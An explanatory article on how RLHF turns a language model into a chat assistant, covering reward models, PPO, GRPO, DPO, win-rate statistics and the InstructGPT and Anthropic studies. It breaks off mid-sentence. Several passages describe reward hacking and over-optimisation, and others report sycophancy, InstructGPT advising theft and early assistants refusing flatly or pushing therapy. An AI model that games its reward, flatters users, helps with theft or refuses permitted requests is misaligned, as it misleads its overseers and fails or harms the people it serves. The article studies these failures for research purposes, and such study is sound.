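# Tuning a Language Model into a Chat Assistant with User Preferences

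## From text predictor to chat assistant: the training steps and the head-to-head test

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model that can only continue text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, which produces a pre-trained model. They then train it further until it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of this further training relies on judgements about which of several answers people prefer, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the approach's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

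In each round of training, a company collects queries, has its current model write several answers to each, records which answers people prefer, trains a new version on those records, and tests it against the old one. If the new version wins, it writes the answers for the next round. OpenAI described the first full pipeline of this kind for a general assistant, InstructGPT, in 2022.

### From continuing to answering

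Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pre-trained model, a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what the list C in the code was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, such as "to store the value of C[0]". This is a reasonable continuation, since a question printed under code often comes from a quiz, where the options come next, but it doesn't help the person who asked. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer this question about half the time. So the model could produce an answer, but nothing in its training made an answer the most likely text to follow a question.

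In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example queries with good answers, put each conversation into a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and continue training the model on them. The task is still to predict the next piece of text, but the data and a few settings change. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, the learning rate is ten to a hundred times smaller than in pre-training, and the error signal usually covers only the assistant's words, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model. Roughly a million prompts are now enough for an excellent starting point, and other language models wrote most of the answers.

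After SFT, a model answers questions, but good demonstrations cost a lot to write and only show it answers to imitate. Comparisons also show it answers to avoid. Lambert's core intuition is that people and AI judges can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

### Collecting queries, answers and rankings

Queries come from customers, users of a free product, or hired workers who invent them. For each query, the current model generates two or more answers, with some randomness so that they differ, and a judge says which is better. This produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same query with one marked as preferred. A full ranking of four answers contains six such pairs.

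Developers can ask raters to compare two answers in several ways. A five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" allows a tie, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. They can also ask raters to score each answer from 1 to 5 and then pair the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one, but training on rankings is more common.

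A company whose product already has users can collect preferences without hiring anyone. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked them to choose one. More often, companies rely on user signals, which are actions that suggest satisfaction, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart reaction, or simply continuing the chat. These signals are plentiful and nearly free, but they give less information than a preference pair because the user sees only one answer and can't compare it with another.

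The preferred answer in a pair may still be a bad one. If both answers are wrong, the label records only which was less wrong or more clearly put. Judges also have preferences that aren't in their instructions. Lambert lists longer answers, certain formatting, appealing opening words, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. Preferences for length and formatting are fairly easy to detect and correct, but sycophancy is harder because the judges themselves enjoy it.

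Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the current chat model (in practice, from its close relatives). Models differ in their phrasing and errors, so a judgment about another model's answers may have little to do with the mistakes the current one makes. The process is a loop mainly because each new version writes differently, which makes comparisons collected on its predecessor less relevant.

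### The reward model

A model may produce millions of answers during training, too many for people to judge each one. Developers instead train a reward model, which takes a query and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of predicting the next word.

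The link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising, over all preference pairs, the loss

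loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If one answer scores 1.2 and another scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that 69% of judges would choose the higher-scoring answer. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the judge chose that answer, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the judge chose the other. In the second case, the training step pushes the two scores toward each other, and the push is much stronger than in the first case.

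Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and two of its features matter later. First, it gives each answer a single strength for all judges and treats disagreement between people as noise around that strength. Second, the score gap measures how many people agree on the better answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4 whether they care a great deal or hardly at all, but if everyone prefers A for a trivial advantage, the gap grows without limit. A cheerful opening line that nearly everyone likes slightly can therefore outscore a correction that some users badly need and others resent.

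### Training the chat model

The chat model is the one that talks to users. With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the chat model for the highest possible score, and the obvious plan goes wrong. A reward model is only accurate on answers like those it saw in training. Push hard enough and the chat model drifts to strange answers that score well for no good reason, which is reward hacking: raising the score without giving the better answers that the score was meant to track. The standard objective therefore has a second term. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, review, training looks for the chat model π that maximises

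E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a query, y is the chat model's answer, and E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score over many queries and answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the chat model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the chat model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the chat model than under the reference model. The number β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away. This second term, the KL penalty, keeps the chat model's answers in the range where the reward model's scores are reliable and stops the chat model from producing only a handful of high-scoring phrases.

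The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does. The ideal chat model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two answers above, whose scores differ by 0.8, this raises the odds of giving the better answer over the worse one by a factor of e^(0.8/β), which is 2.2 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.1. An error of 0.8 in the reward model's scores would change the odds by the same factor.

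Nobody can compute this ideal model directly, because the rescaling runs over every possible answer. Common training methods approximate it, or something similar, in different ways.

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. The chat model writes many answers to each query, 10 to 30 or more. The reward model scores them, the developers keep the best, and the chat model trains on those with the same procedure as in SFT. Lambert gives an example with five queries and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each query gives one training example per query. Keeping the five best answers overall includes two answers to the third query, which scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The second rule therefore tilts the training set toward easy queries. Rejection sampling has no explicit KL penalty, but training only on answers the model already produces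 limits how far it can drift.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that most early work after ChatGPT built on. It also starts from the model's own answers, but it learns from the bad ones as well. The reward model scores a batch of answers, and PPO then raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that went with a better result than expected and lowers it where the result was worse. The difference between the result and the expectation is the advantage, A. To form the expectation PPO trains yet another large network, a value model, which predicts at each token how the answer will turn out. To keep single updates small, it maximises

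min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token that went with a good result gets a push upward until it is 20% more probable than before. After that the formula goes flat and the push stops until the model has written fresh answers. The KL penalty usually enters as a deduction from the reward. Counting the chat model, the reward model, the reference model and the value model, PPO needs four large models at once, and this is its main drawback.

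Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The same company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to train a general chat model and credits it with bringing answers closer to human preferences. The chat model writes a group of answers to one query, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 have an average of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so the advantages are +1.43, −0.65, +0.39 and −1.17. The rest of the method resembles PPO, including the clipping.

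Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages in groups with little variation. Four answers with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would give the last one an advantage of +1.73, more than the clear winner got in the example above, even though the difference is probably noise in the reward model. When a checker marks answers as right or wrong, the same inflation can be useful, because a single correct answer among many failures should get extra weight. Some developers drop the division. Many have also dropped the KL penalty in training for reasoning tasks, where the reward comes from a checker rather than a model of people's preferences.

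Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution described above and turned it around. If the ideal chat model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the ideal chat model: an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the query. In a comparison of two answers to the same query that extra term cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the chat model itself:

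loss = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

At the start, the chat model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the reference model, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the chat model orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

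DPO is much easier to run than PPO. But in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so it never tests the responses the chat model gives as it changes during training. Companies that use DPO over several versions of an assistant have to repeat the loop of collecting new pairs and training on them.

### Measuring a win rate

The chat model is trained to raise its score from the reward model, so a higher score doesn't prove that it has become a better assistant. Proving that requires new head-to-head comparisons between the new version and the old. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which judges prefer the new version's answer.

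Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known public test of this kind in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor to the site types any query, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the operators filter out conversations that mention a model's or a company's name. Companies privately run similar tests on two versions of one assistant, using hired workers, users or another language model as the judge. An A/B test instead assigns each user at random to one of two versions and compares what the users do, so no user sees both answers.

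Hiding which version wrote each answer keeps reputation from influencing the judge, but the order of the answers can also bias the verdict. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, over 96% of the test instructions had at least one verdict that depended on which answer came first. To correct for this, researchers can ask an AI judge twice, once in each order, and average the results. Human judges usually see the answers in random order, which doesn't remove the bias but makes it affect both versions equally on average.

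The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the new version gets 440 wins, 360 losses and 200 ties in 1,000 comparisons. Its win rate is 54% if each tie counts as half a win, 55% if ties are left out, and 44% if only outright wins count. All three are valid, but a published win rate is hard to interpret without its rule for ties. Chatbot Arena also has a button for "both are bad", which a single win rate doesn't show.

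Whatever the rule, the result is an estimate from a sample. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons without ties, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the new version wins 54% of 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from about 51% to 57%, so the new version is probably better. If it wins 54% of only 200 comparisons, the margin is 6.9 points and the interval runs from 47% to 61%, which is consistent with a tie. Smaller gains take more comparisons to confirm. With a measured win rate of 52%, the interval excludes 50% only after about 2,400 comparisons. The formula understates the margin when many votes come from the same few people or cover the same few queries, because such votes are not independent.

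Developers often convert win rates to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The gap in Elo points is

400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

which for 54% gives 28 points. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again in another unit, with one point of reward-model score worth about 174 Elo points.

| Measured win rate | Comparisons | 95% interval | Elo gap (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 200 | 47% to 61% | 28 (−20 to 77) |
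| 54% | 1,000 | 51% to 57% | 28 (6 to 50) |
| 52% | 1,000 | 49% to 55% | 14 (−8 to 36) |
| 52% | 10,000 | 51% to 53% | 14 (7 to 21) |

Converting one win rate to Elo is harmless, but keeping a running Elo rating, as chess federations do, is more of a problem. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that newer games then weigh more than older ones and the ranking depends on the order in which the comparisons arrived. Chiang and colleagues switched Chatbot Arena from Elo to Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all votes together, which they judged better for statistical estimation. Unlike a plain win rate between two versions, both kinds of rating assume that preferences are consistent from one pairing to the next.

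### Adding up small wins

That assumption matters once a company has released a series of versions, because it implies that the company can make steady progress in steps too small to detect individually. Suppose six new versions in a row each win 52% of comparisons with the one before. If preferences are consistent, the odds multiply. Each step has odds of 0.52/0.48, or 1.083, and the sixth power of that is 1.62, so the latest version should beat the original about 62% of the time, a lead of 83 Elo points. With 1,000 comparisons at each step, none of the six wins could be distinguished from a tie on its own, but the chained estimate has an interval of about 54% to 69%.

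But the chained estimate can pick the wrong winner. For example, three equally large groups of users might rank three versions, from best to worst, as 3, 2, 1; 2, 1, 3; and 1, 3, 2. Version 2 would then beat version 1 in 67% of comparisons, because two of the three groups prefer it, and version 3 would beat version 2 by the same margin. The chained estimate would be that version 3 beats version 1 in 80% of comparisons. In a direct comparison, version 3 would win only 33%, because two of the three groups prefer version 1.

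In a comparison of 20 real models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no full circle of this kind once they averaged over all instructions and both orders. They did find smaller discrepancies. The judge rated GPT-4-Turbo level with GPT-4o and gave GPT-4o a 68% win rate over Claude 3 Opus, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the measured figure was 72%. A four-point discrepancy matters little when the win rate is 68%, but it is twice the margin over 50% when the win rate is 52%. The inconsistency also grew as the models became more alike. On single instructions, contradictory verdicts rose from 4% for three models far apart in quality to over 8% for three close together, and successive versions of one assistant are about as close as models get. These verdicts came from an AI judge, and people may be more consistent or less.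 Either way, a company can easily guard against the problem by keeping an old version and comparing each new one directly with it, as well as with the previous version.

Satisfaction ratings from different years are hard to compare because raters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked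 a winner showed no trend. An unchanged assistant will therefore appear to decline if its owner compares this year's ratings with last year's. Having users vote on two versions side by side in the same month largely avoids this problem.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Engineers call a training run "stable" if it does not break down. Rafailov and colleagues are describing how the numbers behave during training when they call DPO stable, as are Ouyang and colleagues when they report that training their largest reward model could be unstable. PPO uses clipping to keep training stable in this sense. Group sequence policy optimization, a later variant of GRPO, does so by computing one probability ratio for a whole answer, because the ratios for single tokens can fluctuate sharply.

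"Stable" has another meaning for people who use an assistant, and the cases below, from 2022 to 2026, concern that meaning. An assistant is stable if people find its new versions at least as good as earlier ones and the new versions lose nothing important. Even a perfectly smooth training run can produce a version that fails this test, because if the training score is flawed, smooth training makes the model learn the flaw sooner.

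A win over the last version is one good measure of stability in this sense, but it is an average, so a new version can win overall while doing badly on a small share of queries. Suppose judges prefer the new version in 55% of comparisons on 98% of queries, but never prefer it on the remaining 2%, say those from users in distress. Its overall win rate is still about 54%.

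## InstructGPT: customers' prompts and hired labellers' rankings

Before InstructGPT, researchers had trained language models on human comparisons mainly for single tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps (SFT, a reward model, then PPO) to the wide range of tasks OpenAI's customers asked for, including Facebook ads and rap lyrics. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the commercial service that gives developers access to its models. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the deployed models were trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method, so the published results are for models similar but not identical to the ones customers used.

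### Where the queries came from

GPT-3's customers usually wrote text for the model to continue, such as a list of baby names that broke off after "Theo", and seldom typed plain instructions. OpenAI therefore asked hired workers, its labellers, to write the first instructions. The labellers wrote some for any task they could think of, some with worked examples, and some to match the uses that people had described when they applied for API access.

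OpenAI released a first model, trained only on demonstrations, in early 2021, and the people who tried it supplied most of the later queries. They used the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on what they typed. The researchers left out queries from customers' finished products, took at most about 200 queries from each customer, and removed personal information from the training data. They also kept customers whose queries were in the test set out of the training set.

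| Training data | Queries from labellers | Queries from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Queries without labels, for PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The researchers built several demonstrations from one instruction by varying the worked examples that came with it, so the dataset has fewer distinct tasks than demonstrations. In the ranking data, 46% of customers' prompts were requests to write something and only 8% were chat. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

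### The labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate queries, and name the cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. The researchers did the flagging and ranking themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

Nineteen labellers answered a survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and about three quarters were under 35. Seventeen thought the pay was fair. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) profiled Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, whose name also appears among the labellers the paper thanks.

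### From one ranking to 36 pairs

For each query, a labeller saw four to nine answers, most of them from SFT models. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7, noted faults such as invented facts, and then ranked all the answers. The researchers welcomed ties but dropped tied pairs before training.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 queries therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. Ranking also saves reading, because labellers comparing two answers at a time would have to read 72 answers instead of nine to produce 36 pairs.

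However, the 36 pairs contain less information than 36 separate judgements would. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. In a strict ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. A ranking also can't record a circular preference, even if the labeller would have shown one when judging the pairs separately.

Because the pairs overlapped, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset. It learned the particular answers in the training data and became worse at predicting preferences between new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model could adjust to the same answer up to eight times in one pass. This is similar to making eight passes over the data, and this reward model overfitted quickly after more than one.

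Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one query in a single training step and averaging their losses, so the reward model adjusts to the whole ranking at once. Training also takes less compute, since the model scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores in all 36 comparisons. Averaging gives every query equal weight; without it, a query with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

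The researchers then used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train chat models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each chat model trained on 256,000 of its own answers, or about eight per query. Human ratings were best when the KL penalty coefficient, β, was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

### What the comparisons showed

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 percentage points, at 95% confidence) on prompts from customers who were not represented in the training set.

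Plain instructions put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested it with a prefix that steered it toward following instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. InstructGPT won 71% ± 4 of comparisons against this prompted GPT-3. Its lead fell from about 300 Elo points to about 155, so the prefix closed roughly half the gap without any training.

The 175-billion-parameter SFT model had learned only from demonstrations, so comparing InstructGPT with it comes closest to isolating what the rankings added. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of these comparisons.

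Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper gives no win rate or margin for this pairing, but its chart shows that the small InstructGPT beat the large SFT model more often than GPT-3 did. The small model was better at doing what customers asked, but that doesn't make it more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

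The choice of queries mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% ± 4 of the time and the T0 model 79% ± 4 of the time. The researchers point out that public collections favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up about 18% of customers' queries, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

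Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They still preferred InstructGPT, and it made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied (21% against 41%). But it had also learned to help with nearly any request. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

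### How far the labellers agreed

Training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. OpenAI also hired held-out labellers, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

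In another test, the researchers split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% ± 0.4 accuracy and those of labellers in the group left out with 69.6% ± 0.9. So the reward models had mostly learned preferences that this kind of worker shares.

How accurately a reward model can predict labellers' choices depends on how their disagreement is spread across the pairs, so 73% agreement isn't necessarily the limit. Suppose 84% of labellers favour the same answer in every pair. Two of them then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a model that always picks the majority's answer is right 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 73% agreement does limit the model to 73%. It's impossible to tell from the training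 data which case is closer to the truth, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons. The data also don't show which queries divide people, and a single average preference suits nobody particularly well on those queries.

### What training on preferences cost

Preference training made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could do. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers wouldn't adopt a method that damaged abilities people cared about. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension. All four scales have a maximum of 100.

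| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pre-training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The remedy in the last column was to keep training the model on its original task. At every training step, the researchers combined the PPO update with an ordinary next-word-prediction update on text from GPT-3's pre-training data. This adds a third term, γ · E[ln π(pre-training text)], to the objective, alongside the reward and the KL penalty.

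The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for each answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. The paper calls this version InstructGPT.

The mix recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The DROP score barely changed, and most of its loss had already happened during SFT. Results were better with a few worked examples in the prompt. DROP recovered to 33.3, compared with GPT-3's 35.3, and SQuAD recovered completely.

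When the researchers raised the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to a hundred times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, performance on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the model's answers to customers' queries, while training on pre-training text gives the model practice on material those queries leave out.

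Mixing in pre-training text lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69%, though this was still far above GPT-3's 25%. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that pre-training text can bring back unwanted behaviour along with the lost skills.

Labellers liked the versions with and without the mix about equally, although one scored 16 points lower than the other on SQuAD, which tests a model on questions about a supplied text. Such questions made up under 3% of customers' queries, so even a large loss on them could hardly affect the win rate, and a developer who relied only on the labellers' comparisons would have missed it.

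### Whose preferences these are

Ouyang and colleagues discuss whose preferences the model learned, and decline to call them "human values". They were the preferences of about 40 paid contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and asked those researchers about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which queries came up, and those customers had joined from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's own employees.

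When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the relevant factors. The researchers suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

The labellers also weren't the customers who had written the prompts. They had to guess what a customer wanted from the text alone, without knowing how the answer would be used, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was unclear. Each training episode ended after one answer. The results therefore show that careful outsiders, judging answers to other people's prompts, preferred InstructGPT's, but not that the customers were more satisfied, or that anyone would enjoy a long conversation with the model or come back the next day.

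Some of this distance may be useful. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a query should also judge the answers, since a separate judge might help avoid sycophancy. If the query is about a business plan, for example, a stranger has less reason than the plan's author to reward an answer that praises it. Companies that later replaced labellers with users got the asker's own reaction but lost that protection. Ouyang and colleagues saw a related conflict, since some of their customers might want a model that keeps people on a platform longer than is good for them.

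### What later developers kept and changed

Later developers kept InstructGPT's basic order, with demonstrations first and preferences after, and Lambert still cites OpenAI's labelling instructions as a popular example for companies that buy preference data. Labellers now usually compare two answers on a graded scale instead of producing long rankings, so there are no overlapping pairs to keep together. Anthropic and Meta collected data in many rounds, whereas InstructGPT's collection was mostly a single round.

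Datasets grew, and machines took over much of the writing and judging. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for SFT, mostly from other models, and about a million preference pairs. It then added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how this kind of reinforcement learning became central in 2025 with DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step.

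Models continued to lose some skills while being trained in others, even after developers moved on from the original recipe. Mixing mathematics, coding and other tasks in one long training run eventually improves some at the expense of others. Lambert and Timbers give this as one reason for a method that spread in 2026. Developers train a separate specialist model for each field, sometimes more than ten, and then train one general model to match the relevant specialist's word probabilities on answers that the general model writes itself. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether training on a well-chosen subset of preference pairs can deliver the gains with less forgetting than training on the full set.

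## Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2-Chat: retraining on fresh comparisons

InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from rankings of answers generated by SFT models. PPO then changed the chat model, so the reward model had to score answers that were less and less like its training data. Because there was only one main round of rankings, the reward model couldn't learn from the new answers.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on how well RLHF generalises, and this mismatch is one of the bound's terms. The term can shrink if developers collect comparisons of responses closer to the current model's. The mismatch can be large in practice. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's character chatbots, reward models picked the preferred answer in only 50–55% of live-chat comparisons from later batches, little better than guessing.

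The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons after each round of training, as Anthropic did for an assistant in 2022 and Meta did for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. Each reward model is used to train the chat model, which then generates the answers that the next reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop as a game between the two models. Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2-Chat are long obsolete, but Lambert still cites them as evidence that several stages of RLHF help, in a field where companies publish little about how they collect preferences.

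### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid crowdworkers to chat with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two answers and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Unlike InstructGPT's labellers, who judged answers to customers' queries, these workers judged answers to their own messages.

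Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of it. The researchers selected workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, but didn't test how well they judged answers. Workers and researchers were later found to agree on only about 63% of comparisons. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

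Anthropic gave a pre-trained model a long prompt of exemplary conversations, then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt. It did this instead of SFT on human demonstrations. The resulting model wrote the first answers, and better models wrote the later ones.

| Who wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
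| Starting model, showing the best of several answers (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, renewed about weekly for some five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

For the harmfulness comparisons, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful answer to explore how badly it could behave. The resulting data taught the reward model which answers to avoid but contained few good replies to harmful requests, so the assistant could easily learn to score well by refusing flatly. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness queries. In its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), it kept human judgements for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness.

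### How reward grows with distance

Bai and colleagues noticed that, for much of training, the chat model's reward score rose in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in score therefore required four times the KL divergence.

They explain this by considering a small change of size δ to the starting model. The KL divergence between the original and changed models can't be negative and is zero when they are identical, so it starts at a minimum and grows in proportion to δ². The starting model hasn't been trained to maximize the reward, so it isn't at a maximum, and the reward grows in proportion to δ. The increase in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

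The formula for the ideal chat model gives the same result in a simple case. Suppose the scores of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Multiplying each answer's probability by e^(r/β) shifts the curve upward without changing its width, and

gain in average score = s · √(2 · KL)

With s = 1, a KL divergence of 2 gives a two-point gain in score, and a divergence of 8 gives a four-point gain. If the reward model were right, the model with the two-point gain would win 88% of comparisons with the starting model, and the model with the four-point gain would win 98%.

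Anthropic relied very little on the KL penalty to limit this movement. The coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The main protection against reward hacking was therefore the quality of the reward model.

### Two reward models from one dataset

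Having people compare versions from different points in training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also devised a cheaper test of whether a higher score means a better assistant. They split their comparisons in half at random and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a chat model to score well on the first reward model and tracked its score on the second, which was not used to train it.

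Scores from both reward models should rise together if the chat model is improving, but only the first reward model's score should keep rising if the chat model is exploiting quirks the first reward model picked up from its half of the data. The two scores agreed until the chat model had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first reward model gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

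The test can reveal over-optimisation but can't rule it out, because both halves of the data come from the same workers judging the same models. If the workers reward confident mistakes, both reward models learn to do the same, and their scores rise together. The researchers found a likely example of this when they tested a reward model on comparisons they had written themselves. On a question about how a US presidential election works, it scored a fluent explanation that gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) far above an admission of not knowing.

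*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) got around the cost of human labels by letting a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. This model labelled the comparisons, other reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers could check the true score at any point in training. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning follows

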